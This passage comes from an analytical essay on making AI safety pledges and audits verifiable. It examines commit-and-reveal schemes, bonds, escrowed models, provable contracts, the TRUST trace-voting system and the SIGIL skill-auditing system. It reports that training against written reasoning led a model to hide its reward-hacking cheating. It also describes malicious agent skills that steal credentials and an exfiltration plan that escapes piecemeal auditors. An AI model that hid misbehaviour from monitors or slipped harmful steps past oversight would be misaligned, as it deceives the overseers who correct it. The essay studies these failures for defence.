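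Even a reliable date doesn't show that the developer made the pledge before testing started. The developer could run the tests privately in January, see a score of 27, and pledge a limit of 30 in February. The auditor can reduce this risk by withholding its questions until the pledge is on record, although a developer that has tried similar questions will still be able to predict the score fairly well.

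### Contradictory pledges

Commit-and-reveal has a more serious loophole, because the developer can file several pledges and reveal only one that it kept. On 1 February it could file three, with limits of 10, 20 and 30, and if the model then solved 27 tasks, reveal only the third. The other two look like random numbers, and if they came from different accounts, nobody can connect them to the developer. Xiong and colleagues found that the typical fee for a rating on Ethereum was 5.5 cents. At that price, the developer could file a pledge for every limit from 0 to 100 for less than $6.

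Scientific studies registered in advance have the same problem. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) describes researchers who leave out data that contradict a registered hypothesis, or repeat an experiment until it gives the result they want.

A smart contract can close most of the loophole with four rules:

- **Registered identity.** The contract accepts pledges only from an account that belongs to a known developer, and readers ignore pledges made anywhere else.
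- **Numbering.** It numbers each developer's pledges in order, so everyone can see how many exist.
- **Deadline.** Each pledge has a date by which the developer must reveal it.
- **Deposit.** The developer gets its deposit back only if it reveals a matching document and nonce in time.

The developer must now either open all three pledges, which publicly exposes the contradiction between them, or lose the deposits on those it keeps sealed. Unlike most penalties in this field, this one needs no oracle, since the contract can recompute the hashes. Somebody still has to confirm which account belongs to which developer, and the contract can check only whether a developer revealed its pledge, not whether it kept it. The deposit also has to be large enough to make revealing the better choice. If the developer would lose a $10 million launch by opening the pledge with the limit of 10, it will forfeit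 a $10,000 deposit instead.

Audits can have the same problem as pledges, because a developer could start many and report only the best one. If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each audit by luck, its chance of passing at least one of 20 independent audits is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, addresses this by counting every audit that starts, including abandoned ones, against an error budget set in advance. If the auditor divides a 5% budget equally among 20 attempts, each attempt can have at most a 0.25% chance of a lucky pass.

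### Anthropic's sealed list of security flaws

Anthropic already publishes hashes for security flaws that its models find in other people's software, so that it can show later what it had found without helping attackers now. By 2 November 2026 it had listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding. It publishes a finding's details when the disclosure period ends, and readers can then check them against the hash.

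Under the rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, Anthropic must keep every hash on the list and mark withdrawn entries. This is a good but incomplete defence against selective revealing. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell a false alarm from a corrected description. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. The hashed fields do not include a nonce, but they contain so much technical detail that guessing them would be very hard.

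Anthropic faces no automatic penalty for revealing a finding late. About three weeks after the list appeared, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, wrote in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were still sealed past Anthropic's 90-day limit. Garrity also complained that a prominent flaw in the operating system FreeBSD was missing. Anthropic has since revealed many more findings, including the FreeBSD flaw.

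A smart contract could have taken a deposit on day 91, but that might not have been better. Anthropic's policy allows extensions when the software's maintainers are making progress on a fix, and publishing an unfixed flaw on time could help attackers. An AI developer might have equally good reasons to delay revealing a dangerous test result. A contract that allowed exceptions would need someone to judge whether each one was justified.

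### Tang's proposal for escrowed models

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang 2026) applies the same idea to whole models. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, published the proposal in August after SpaceXAI asked for help with releasing its recommendation engine. Tang wants the deployed model to match the audited one, and wants outsiders to be able to confirm that the published test record is complete. Makers of operating systems can publish a hash of every component so that people can check that two copies are the same, but AI developers generally publish nothing similar.

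Tang proposes three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed version in the model's identifier.
2. It runs the tests for its published safety report inside a secure enclave, which produces complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation of the software.
3. It places a copy identical to the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing it. For example, it might do so once publicly available models are ahead on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

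Before the reveal, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular answers.

Tang does not mention a blockchain, and none of the steps requires one. A timestamping service could date the hashes, and a transparency log could store them. A blockchain could add a deposit that the developer loses if it fails to complete the reveal, the step where it has the strongest reason to back out.

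The proposal relies heavily on *deterministic inference*, in which the same model always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a customer saves a question and the model's answer in 2026, then puts the question to the revealed copy in 2029. If the two answers match exactly, she probably used that model. If they differ, she can conclude that the developer switched models, but only if the original model would have given the same answer again.

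AI services normally don't give exactly the same answer to the same request twice. Some of the variation is deliberate, because models choose each word partly at random, and the developer can remove it by recording and reusing the starting number for the random choices. The rest arises because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

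Software can enforce a fixed order, but it usually runs slower as a result. Tang links to a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models, but does not estimate the slowdown. Different chips may also round differently, so the escrow would need to include the software and specify the hardware. If the model had searched the web, someone would also need the pages it retrieved.

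A looser test may be more practical. The checker runs the saved answer through the revealed model, rather than generating a new one, and measures how likely the model was to choose each word. This allows for rounding differences but might miss a small change to the model.

Matching hashes also don't show how the developer made the model, and outsiders can't find out by repeating the training. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* proposes that a trusted system or outside party certify each training step as it happens.

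The escrow also raises practical questions. Somebody has to guard a copy that would be worth stealing, and Tang doesn't specify who. Someone must decide whether public models are ahead on every risk, which could be as contentious as the original audit. The check also comes so late that customers might learn in 2029 that a safety report from 2026 described a different system, after the developer has earned most of its money from the model.

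### How large a bond must be

A developer could back its pledge with a bond, a stake that it loses if it breaks its word. To see how large the bond must be, let *G* be the developer's gain from a breach, for example from launching a model early, and assume that it keeps this gain even after detection. Let *B* be the bond and *p* the chance that someone proves the breach to the contract. Breaking the pledge brings in *G* for certain and costs *B* with probability *p*, so the average profit is *G* − *pB*. A developer that cares only about average profit will keep its pledge if

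*pB* > *G*, or equivalently *B* > *G*/*p*.

If a developer would gain $10 million from a breach and the chance of proving it is 0.1, the bond must exceed $100 million to deter it. Confiscating the gain when a breach is proved would lower the minimum only to $90 million, because the developer would still keep the gain from nine breaches in ten.

The probability *p* is easy to overestimate because someone has to discover the breach, obtain evidence that they can disclose, and convince the oracle. If each step has a 50% chance of success, *p* is only 0.125. If the oracle also has a chance *q* of taking an honest developer's bond by mistake, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*B* > *G*. With *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.02, the bond must exceed $125 million, and an honest developer would lose an average of $2.5 million on a bond of that size.

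Locking up so much money is expensive even if nothing goes wrong, because the developer could have invested it elsewhere. The figures in the table are calculated for a gain of $10 million, no mistaken penalties, and a 5% annual return on that alternative investment.

| Chance of proving a breach | Bond must exceed | Return given up each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 million | $1 million |
| 0.1 | $100 million | $5 million |
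| 0.01 | $1 billion | $50 million |

If a breach has a 0.1 chance of being proven, an honest developer gives up $10 million over two years, as much as it would have gained by cheating. It will agree to the bond only if the pledge brings in customers, satisfies a regulator or has some other large benefit. If the bond is held in ether and the price of ether halves, a $100 million bond is worth $50 million and no longer deters the breach.

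The largest AI developers could afford $100 million, but few auditors could post anything comparable. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 for a basic audit and expects a lenient report to bring it another $1 million of work. With *p* at 0.1, its bond would have to exceed $10 million, or 20 times its fee. A bond that large would exclude most new firms from a field that already has too few auditors. An insurer could post the bond for a premium, and would probably want to inspect the auditor first. But an insured auditor would have less to lose, unless the insurer could recover the money from it.

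Raising *p* is usually a better use of money, since an increase from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the required bond by four-fifths. The contract could pay part of a forfeited bond to whoever proves the breach, which would encourage whistleblowers but also false accusations. The rest should not go to any fund that the developer controls.

No company could post a large enough bond for the highest stakes. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) considers agreements not to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He argues that breaking such an agreement could bring a tremendous advantage, and that the parties should publicly agree to a punishment that more than outweighs it. The reasoning is the same as in the formula, but the gain is so large that only governments could plausibly impose the penalty.

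### Contracts that require a proof

A bond penalises a developer after the breach, when the harm may be irreversible. In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Steve Omohundro, who heads the company Beneficial AI Research, proposes "provable contracts" that would block a forbidden action before it happens. The essay builds on a 2023 paper he wrote with the physicist Max Tegmark. Omohundro expects liability law to fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level thinking ability, because such systems could hide their origins and people could run them anonymously.

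A provable contract states a constraint in a formal mathematical language, such as Lean, whereas an ordinary smart contract has to specify what to do in every situation. To act, an AI system submits the proposed action with a proof that the action satisfies the constraint. A program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. Nobody needs to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it was very hard. Omohundro points to a proof checker with only 708 lines of code.

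A provable contract would add little to the pledge about hacking tasks, because an ordinary smart contract could check that the auditor had signed a score of 20 or less. Provable contracts are more useful when nobody can list the acceptable actions in advance. For instance, a company could let an AI agent install any program that comes with a proof that it can't change files outside one folder.

The constraint works only if the AI system has no way around the checker. The checker must control access to whatever the system could act on, such as networks, software or robots, and must run on secure hardware or a blockchain. Omohundro warns that an attacker with physical access can probe and alter a chip, and that certain patterns of memory access can flip stored bits, which would undermine a proof about the software. A blockchain is less vulnerable because it can tolerate some compromised computers.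 But a smart contract directly controls only what is on its blockchain. It could stop a model from running in a data centre only if the centre's hardware enforced its decisions. Omohundro accepts that preventing harm in this way needs a "much more radical change in infrastructure" than tracing it afterwards.

Safety is also hard to state in mathematical terms. Omohundro concedes that formalising the relevant parts of fields such as engineering and economics will take enormous effort, but says AI can translate existing textbooks and manuals into formal versions, typically 4 to 10 times as long as the originals. AI has become so good at formal proofs that getting the rules right now looks harder than proving that an action follows them. If a translation is subtly wrong, the checker will enforce the wrong rule.

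The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on existing tests may only mean that training taught the model to game them. Cotra is not responding to Omohundro, but this seems a strong objection to using provable contracts for most of the claims that auditors examine. A rule about which files a program may change is easy to state precisely, but a claim like "This model will not give meaningful help with a cyberattack" is not, because people disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

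Keep The Future Human, a website that calls for strict limits on autonomous AI, defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number, as in other safety-critical fields. It suggests that formal verification could bring the number of failures close to zero, but with AI systems built quite differently from today's. Under this definition, no one would have to prove that a model can never fail, but someone would still have to define what counts as a failure before calculating its probability.

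## TRUST: many auditors voting on a model's written reasoning

When nobody can state a safety requirement as a mathematical rule, someone has to judge whether a model meets it. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes having many auditors vote on a blockchain, so that the result doesn't depend on a single judge. The auditors examine the model's *reasoning trace*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

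The expanded April 2026 version of *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented medical example to show why checking only the answer isn't enough. A 58-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 2 on a scale that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe blood thinners. One reasoning trace reaches 2 by taking each fact from his notes. Another also reaches 2, but it confuses his age with his weight, skips a rule and guesses from a kidney test that he has high blood pressure. The model that wrote the second trace would probably fail with a slightly different patient.

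### From a trace to a verdict

The October 2025 design works as follows:

1. A developer or customer submits a trace, and the system mixes it with other people's traces so that auditors can't tell whose it is.
2. A language model splits the trace into segments and arranges them in a graph. The graph has five levels, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and its links show which segments depend on which.
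3. The system assigns each segment to programs, language models or people, depending on its difficulty and type.
4. A smart contract picks several auditors for each segment, taking account of their stake and expertise.
5. The auditors vote by commit-and-reveal, so nobody can copy a vote before submitting their own.
6. The contract counts the votes on each segment, combines the results into a verdict on the whole trace, and rewards or slashes the auditors.

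The blockchain stores the vote commitments, the outcomes and some data about the session. The text stays off-chain on IPFS, a file-sharing network that finds each file by its hash.

In one of the paper's example problems, builders finish a third of a tunnel, then switch to equipment that is 20% faster but work only 80% of their former hours. A program can check that 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the new daily output as a share of the old, but a language model or a person has to judge whether "speed" in the problem means distance per hour or per day.

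### The arithmetic of independent votes

Suppose *k* auditors vote on a segment and at least *q* of them must vote correctly. Each auditor is malicious with probability ρ and then always votes wrongly. An honest auditor makes a mistake with probability ε. Huang and colleagues give the chance of a correct result as

p = Σ C(k, m) ρ^m (1 − ρ)^(k−m) × Σ C(k−m, c) (1 − ε)^c ε^(k−m−c)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The first sum runs over the number of malicious auditors, *m*, from 0 to *k*. The second runs over the number of correct votes, *c*, from *q* to *k* − *m*.

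The formula can be much simpler. An auditor votes correctly only if they are honest and make no mistake, which has probability *a* = (1 − ρ)(1 − ε). If the auditors are independent, the number of correct votes follows an ordinary binomial distribution, as with tosses of a biased coin:

p = Σ C(k, c) a^c (1 − a)^(k−c), with *c* from *q* to *k*.

For human auditors, Huang and colleagues use an error rate of 0.30 and a malicious share of 0.10, so *a* = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance that at least three of five votes are correct is then about 0.73. The table gives this chance for other malicious shares at the same error rate.

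| Malicious share | One auditor is correct | At least 3 of 5 are correct | At least 4 of 5 are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Both versions of TRUST promise correct audits with up to 30% malicious participants. At that level, each human auditor is wrong more often than right, so a majority vote of five people is correct slightly less than half the time, and adding more people makes it less accurate. The guarantee for whole traces depends heavily on the segments checked by programs and language models, since Huang and colleagues assume that programs never err and that language models err 5% of the time and are never malicious.

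The April version requires a two-thirds majority, which means four votes out of five. Huang and colleagues put the chance of a correct result at 0.847 for a group of people with the same error rate and share of malicious members, but their formula gives 0.39.

The system approves a whole trace if the total weight of the segments that passed reaches a set share of the maximum. For example, a sound trace might have 100 equally weighted segments, of which programs check 60, language models 30 and people 10. With five auditors on each segment and a simple majority, about 97 segments would pass on average. If the threshold is 75, the chance of wrongly rejecting the trace is below 1 in 20,000, by a standard inequality for sums of independent votes.

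That is reassuring for sound traces, but one bad step can make reasoning fail. If auditors correctly reject the one segment with a fatal error and approve the other 99, the trace still passes. This rule would approve a trace even if auditors rejected 25 of its 100 segments.

The April version fixes this by also requiring every segment on the chain from the goal to the answer to pass. But then one mistaken panel can make a sound trace fail. With a 39% chance of reaching the correct result, a human panel would reject a sound segment 61% of the time. By default, the model may rewrite a rejected step for up to five rounds. If a new panel votes each time, five attempts raise a sound step's chance of approval from 39% to 92%, but they also raise a wrong step's chance from 7% to 29%.

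### Paying for correct votes

TRUST rewards correct votes and sometimes slashes auditors for wrong ones. In the example that both versions use, a correct vote earns 6 units, and a wrong vote costs 8 units with probability 0.5. The average payoffs per segment are:

- **Honest auditor, wrong 30% of the time:** 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = +3.0
- **Malicious auditor, always wrong:** −0.5 × 8 = −4.0

Huang and colleagues calculate that a malicious auditor has a less than 10^−27 chance of breaking even over a day with 1,440 segments. Each wrong vote also lowers the auditor's reputation, which raises the probability of slashing.

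These figures assume that the contract can determine which votes were right, in which case it wouldn't need auditors. The April version defines a correct vote as one that agrees with the consensus. Suppose the contract rewards agreement with the majority on a panel of five, and each of the other four members is right with probability 0.63. An honest auditor then earns about +3.4 on average. A malicious one earns about +0.7 instead of losing 4.0, because the majority is often wrong. Auditors who coordinate or take bribes could earn more.

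An auditor can also profit by approving every segment without reading it. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of reasoning segments are correct, so this auditor would earn between 3.0 and 4.5 per segment even if the contract always scored votes against the correct answer. That is at least as much as an honest auditor would earn.

The proposed remedy is to plant segments with known errors and to watch for auditors whose approval rate stays the same however hard the segments are. This is sensible because planted errors are the only segments for which the right answer is known. But if 85% of real segments are sound, nearly 18% of all segments would have to be planted errors before approving everything paid less than honest auditing. A special penalty for missing a planted error would reduce that share.

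### The experiments

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues took 200 traces from a public set based on MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level multiple-choice questions. They compared TRUST with single language models and with simple votes among those models, then flipped some votes at random to simulate corrupt auditors.

| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
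| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |

TRUST scored highest throughout. Its lead over majority voting shrank from 3.7 points to 2.0, although the paper describes a widening gap. At 20%, the spread in TRUST's own results was 3.8 points. The tests stopped at 20%, so the 30% figure comes only from theory. Random flips are also a mild attack, since real attackers could concentrate on the one segment that matters.

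The labels used to score the auditors contain errors. *VersaPRM* (2025) introduced the traces, using one Llama language model to write them and a larger one to label the steps. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of the labels on traces marked correct and 70% on traces marked wrong, and estimated that about 75% of all traces had correct labels. A perfect auditor might therefore score only about 75%, and an auditor that made the same mistakes as the labelling model would have them counted as correct. The labelling model was also given the right answers and definitions of a bad step. When the researchers removed both, their agreement on the traces marked correct fell from 83% to 7%.

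A second experiment tested whether auditors favour their own model's reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, approved its own traces far more often than another model's, a gap of 44.4 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that TRUST removes this bias and is more accurate than voting. TRUST scored 34.1%, higher than the simple votes (16.9% to 30.5%) but lower than GPT-OSS-20B alone (60.9%) and Qwen-7B (38.4%).

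In the human trial, 15 doctoral students in computer science audited reasoning about 10 grade-school maths problems. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of errors auditors catch with the share of their alarms that are real. A perfect auditor scores 1. People working alone scored 0.77, and TRUST, which combined them with models and programs, scored 0.89. When the researchers cut the traces at random or at fixed lengths instead of building the graph, the score dropped to 0.40. This is the best evidence that the graph helps, but results on ten easy problems are little guide to how experts would do on frontier research or hacking tasks.

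In the October version, building the graph could take 2.5 to 7.5 minutes with a general-purpose model, at 30–90 seconds for each of the five steps. The April version reports 2.1 seconds for the whole graph and 7.5 seconds for an audit without people, compared with 5.2 seconds for a single model. People add one to five minutes, and a thorough audit may take up to a day. The breakdown omits the time auditors get to commit and then reveal their votes.

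### Auditors who make the same mistakes

The voting formulas work only if auditors err independently. With five language models that each err 5% of the time, a majority is wrong on about 0.12% of segments. If all five auditors secretly run the same model and always get the same result, the majority is wrong on 5%, about 43 times as often. Commit-and-reveal doesn't prevent this, because auditors running the same model can make the same mistake without seeing each other's votes.

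Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information a panel has, Kohli used the formula

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

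where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, *n* is 2.18, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. However many models join, *n* can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%) and far below the 94% that independent voters with the same error rates would reach. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong.

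If TRUST's language models had the same correlation, its error rate could be much higher than the formula gives. In a simple model where all five auditors give the same verdict on 39% of segments and vote independently on the rest, a majority would be wrong on about 2% of segments, 17 times the rate if all votes were independent.

Other studies find correlated errors on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as auditors switch to better models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading model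 families had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

More encouragingly, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that at least one was right on almost every multiple-choice question, though there were some open-ended maths and coding problems that none of them solved. A panel therefore often includes a model with the right answer, but a majority vote may not select it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

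Huang and colleagues acknowledge in April that auditors' errors may be correlated and suggest using models from different families, as Kohli's panel already did. Variety is also hard to enforce on an open network, because auditors have a financial reason to run the cheapest model, and human auditors might secretly consult a model too. Programs and attentive human experts are probably better sources of independent votes, but programs can check only some segments, and people are expensive. At the April version's prices, five auditors on each segment of the 100-segment trace would cost roughly $50 to $520 in total, almost all of it for the ten segments that people check.

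### How well segments keep secrets

Developers have good reason to hide reasoning traces, because competitors can train their own models on them. TRUST therefore shows each auditor only a few segments of a trace. The April version encrypts each segment with its own key, but auditors also receive the keys to the segments directly above theirs for context. Huang and colleagues claim that colluding auditors can't reconstruct a complete workflow if they make up less than a third of all auditors.

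A group of auditors can learn much of a trace without reconstructing all of it. If the group holds a share *f* of the seats and the system picks five auditors at random for each segment, the group sees a given segment with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^5. With 10% of the seats it would see 41% of the segments, and with 30% it would see 83%. Adding auditors makes the votes more reliable but exposes more of the text. The October experiments did not test whether auditors could reconstruct a trace.

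Whoever splits up the trace has to read all of it. If an outside service splits it, the developer must trust that service with its secrets. If the developer splits it, everyone else must trust the developer not to omit or edit an embarrassing passage.

Huang and colleagues concede that segmentation can hide errors as well as secrets. One segment might give a speed in kilometres per hour and a later one treat the same number as metres per second, though each looks correct on its own. Segmentation can also hide dangerous plans. An agent stealing data might read a settings file, open a network connection and send a file, and three auditors who each saw only one of these steps could reasonably approve it.

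### A permissioned or a public blockchain

The April version is inconsistent about which kind of blockchain it uses. Its overview specifies a permissioned one, but its section on commercial plans puts the contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, with most of the voting on cheaper networks connected to it. Another section describes the auditors as a permissionless network that anyone can join by putting up a stake. This is compatible with a permissioned blockchain, because the voters need not maintain the ledger.

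The choice of blockchain affects both cost and trust. A trace with 100 segments and five auditors on each needs 500 commitments and 500 reveals. These would cost $55 on Ethereum, at the typical fee of 5.5 cents for an ERC-8004 rating, and about $2.50 on Base. A permissioned blockchain could be even cheaper, but if its members were AI developers, outsiders would have little reason to prefer it to a database run by a regulator.

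Stake also matters more in April. Auditors with larger stakes are more likely to get a seat, and their votes count for more. On a five-seat panel, an auditor with more than 34% of the stake can block approval alone, and one with 66% can grant it alone.

### Sound reasoning and safe behaviour

Even a perfect audit of a trace checks only what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model may arrive at an answer first and write a justification afterwards, or hide information in innocent-looking text. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for whether its models' written reasoning reflects their actual reasoning.

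Rewarding traces that look good could make this worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small training run where the training process could penalise what a model wrote in its reasoning, terms related to cheating on tasks became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that trained its models to pass TRUST audits might likewise get cleaner traces and more hidden misbehaviour.

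Correct reasoning can also be dangerous. An auditor who checks only the logic would approve an error-free trace that explains how to break into a hospital's computers. Huang and colleagues intend TRUST to check for harm as well, but the October experiments measured only whether auditors spotted flawed reasoning, not whether they recognised harmful requests or plans.

The April version comes closer to testing safety. Before an AI agent takes a sensitive action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, auditors vote on whether the action fits the agent's goal and breaks any rules. Huang and colleagues report that, on two sets of agent tasks, the voting cut the rate of harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4% and raised the share of tasks completed from 67.3% to 71.8%. They don't state how many tasks they ran or what counted as harmful. The average delay was 340 milliseconds, compared with 7.5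 seconds for a full audit, so most actions presumably went ahead without a full vote.

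## SIGIL: auditors who lose money for approving malicious agent skills

Unlike TRUST, which pays people to judge what an AI model has written, SIGIL, another 2026 design, pays them to judge *skills* before a model reads them. A skill is a package of written instructions and small programs that shows an AI agent how to do a particular task. A skill for expense claims, for instance, might contain a page of instructions, a program that reads receipts and a template for the finished claim.

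Anthropic released the format on 16 October 2025, and many other agents now support it (Cano Gabarda, 2026, *Agent Skills*). People share skills on online marketplaces. This is risky because an agent can't reliably tell a skill's text apart from the user's instructions, and a skill's programs can often do anything the user can.

### Harmless when audited, malicious when loaded

Marketplaces scan skills for malicious content, but a skill can change after the scan. In a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs uncovered in 2026, attackers copied existing skills, waited until the harmless copies had many downloads, and then added code that stole passwords and cloud credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

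Agents often cannot detect such a change. Red Hat (2026) describes plug-ins for Anthropic's coding agent whose updates have no fixed version or hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever its developer posted last. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in which software checks a package's signature only at installation.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, which is designed to close this gap. SIGIL's auditors approve one exact version of a skill, and the agent can load only that version.

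### One skill from submission to loading

Suppose a developer wants to publish the skill for expense claims.

1. The developer sends the skill to a smart contract, lists the tools and data that it needs, and pays for the audit. The skill's identifier is the hash H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ time), where ‖ means joining the pieces together.
2. At least five auditors claim the job, and each locks up a deposit.
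3. The auditors examine the skill by any method they like. They might scan the code for suspicious commands, ask a language model about it or run it in an isolated test environment. Each sends back a signed verdict of "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain".
4. The contract weights each vote by the auditor's reputation, a number from 0 to 1,000. It approves the skill if "safe" votes make up at least 0.6 of the total weight, leaving out abstentions.
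5. The approved skill goes into a registry with its list of permissions, the audit report and a link to the previous version.
6. When a user's agent needs the skill, a program called the Skill Verification Loader fetches the entry, checks the content and compares the skill's permissions with those that the user allows. Only then does it pass the skill to the agent.

Any edit changes the identifier, so the new version needs its own audit. The old version stays available in the meantime. The attackers that Zenity found would therefore have had to get their malicious update past the auditors.

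A developer can also encrypt a skill and sell access to it, or keep the file private and register only its hash. Auditors of these skills receive a key or a copy, and put up a further deposit that they lose if somebody proves they leaked the content.

When an agent loads several skills, the loader grants it only the permissions that all of them share, unless the user approves others. If one skill can read email and another can send files, the agent gets neither permission by default, so the second skill can't quietly send out email that the first one reads.

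The hash covers only the package, so it stays the same when content the package links to changes. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a security company's harmless-looking skill that passed marketplace checks. The company then changed the content behind a link in the skill. SIGIL could stop this only if auditors rejected the link or the permissions blocked it. SIGIL also depends on the loader working properly. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in four coding agents that let a plug-in's owner substitute malicious code even when the user had pinned the plug-in to a specific version.

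Another weakness is that the weighted vote can let one auditor outvote four others. New auditors start with a reputation of 100, so an auditor with 1,000 has 71% of the weight (1,000/1,400) in a vote with four newcomers. This weakens Shen and colleagues' claim that requiring five auditors prevents one dishonest auditor from approving a skill alone.

### What auditors earn and lose

Each skill has a standard reward, *R*, which rises with the skill's length. An auditor with reputation *r* earns *R* × *r*/1,000, minus a protocol fee, for voting with the final result and loses 2*R* for voting against it. Before the fee, an auditor at full reputation needs two correct votes to make up for one wrong vote, while a newcomer, who earns a tenth of the reward, needs 20.

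Let *p* be the share of votes in which the auditor agrees with the result. Ignoring the protocol fee and the cost of doing the work, the auditor breaks even when

*p* × *R* × *r*/1,000 = (1 − *p*) × 2*R*, which gives *p* = 2 / (2 + *r*/1,000).

| Reputation | Reward for agreeing | Agreement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (newcomer) | 0.1*R* | 95.2% |
| 250 | 0.25*R* | 88.9% |
| 500 | 0.5*R* | 80.0% |
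| 1,000 (maximum) | *R* | 66.7% |

This makes it expensive to create many false identities and vote carelessly with them. But honest newcomers face the same odds, and a good auditor who disagrees with the others on one skill in ten would lose money for a long time.

Reputation changes more slowly than money. Under the recommended settings, everyone who voted "safe" on an approved skill gains 15 reputation points if it causes no trouble during a monitoring period, and loses 30 if it later proves malicious. Reputations also shrink by about 0.5% per period, so that auditors can't rely on old work. Even without this shrinkage, a newcomer would need at least 60 successful approvals to reach the maximum. The stated rules give no reputation for correctly rejecting a malicious skill, which may tempt ambitious auditors to look for skills they can approve.

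### Penalties after an approval

Anyone can challenge an approved skill by submitting evidence. If a second audit confirms the original verdict, the challenger pays for that audit. If it reverses an approval, every auditor who voted "safe" loses 2*R*. The contract gives 30% of this money to the whistleblower, 40% to the auditors who voted "unsafe" and 30% to the project's treasury.

Suppose five auditors at full reputation approve a malicious skill by three votes to two. The two dissenters immediately lose 2*R* each. If a whistleblower later proves the skill malicious, the three approvers pay a total of 6*R*, of which the whistleblower gets 1.8*R* and each dissenter gets 1.2*R*, leaving each dissenter with a net loss of 0.8*R*. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this share may not cover a dissenter's loss and add a reputation bonus to compensate.

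An auditor who spots the danger but expects to lose the vote three to two therefore has a financial reason to go along with the majority. Let *d* be the chance that somebody later exposes the skill. Voting "safe" pays *R* − 2*dR* on average, and voting "unsafe" pays −2*R* + 1.2*dR*. Without counting reputation, dissent pays better only if *d* is above 94%. A larger share for dissenters would help, but Shen and colleagues kept it below 100% so that auditors wouldn't hold back evidence while the pool grew.

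### A simulation that pays everyone in full

To test the incentives over time, Shen and colleagues simulated 20 auditors for 600 rounds, with five chosen at random each round. Each auditor started with 100 credits and a reputation of 100.

| Type of auditor | Final credits | Final reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 189 | 745 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 148 | 327 |
| Malicious half the time | 35 | 12 |
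| Correct 30% of the time | 0 | 6 |

Reasonably competent auditors appear to make a living in the simulation because it paid everyone the full reward of 0.56 credits per correct vote, as though they all had a reputation of 1,000. Under SIGIL's actual rule, an auditor with a reputation of 327 must agree with the result 86% of the time to break even, so the auditors who were right 80% of the time would have lost money. Over about 150 audits each, they would have finished with roughly 82 credits instead of 148.

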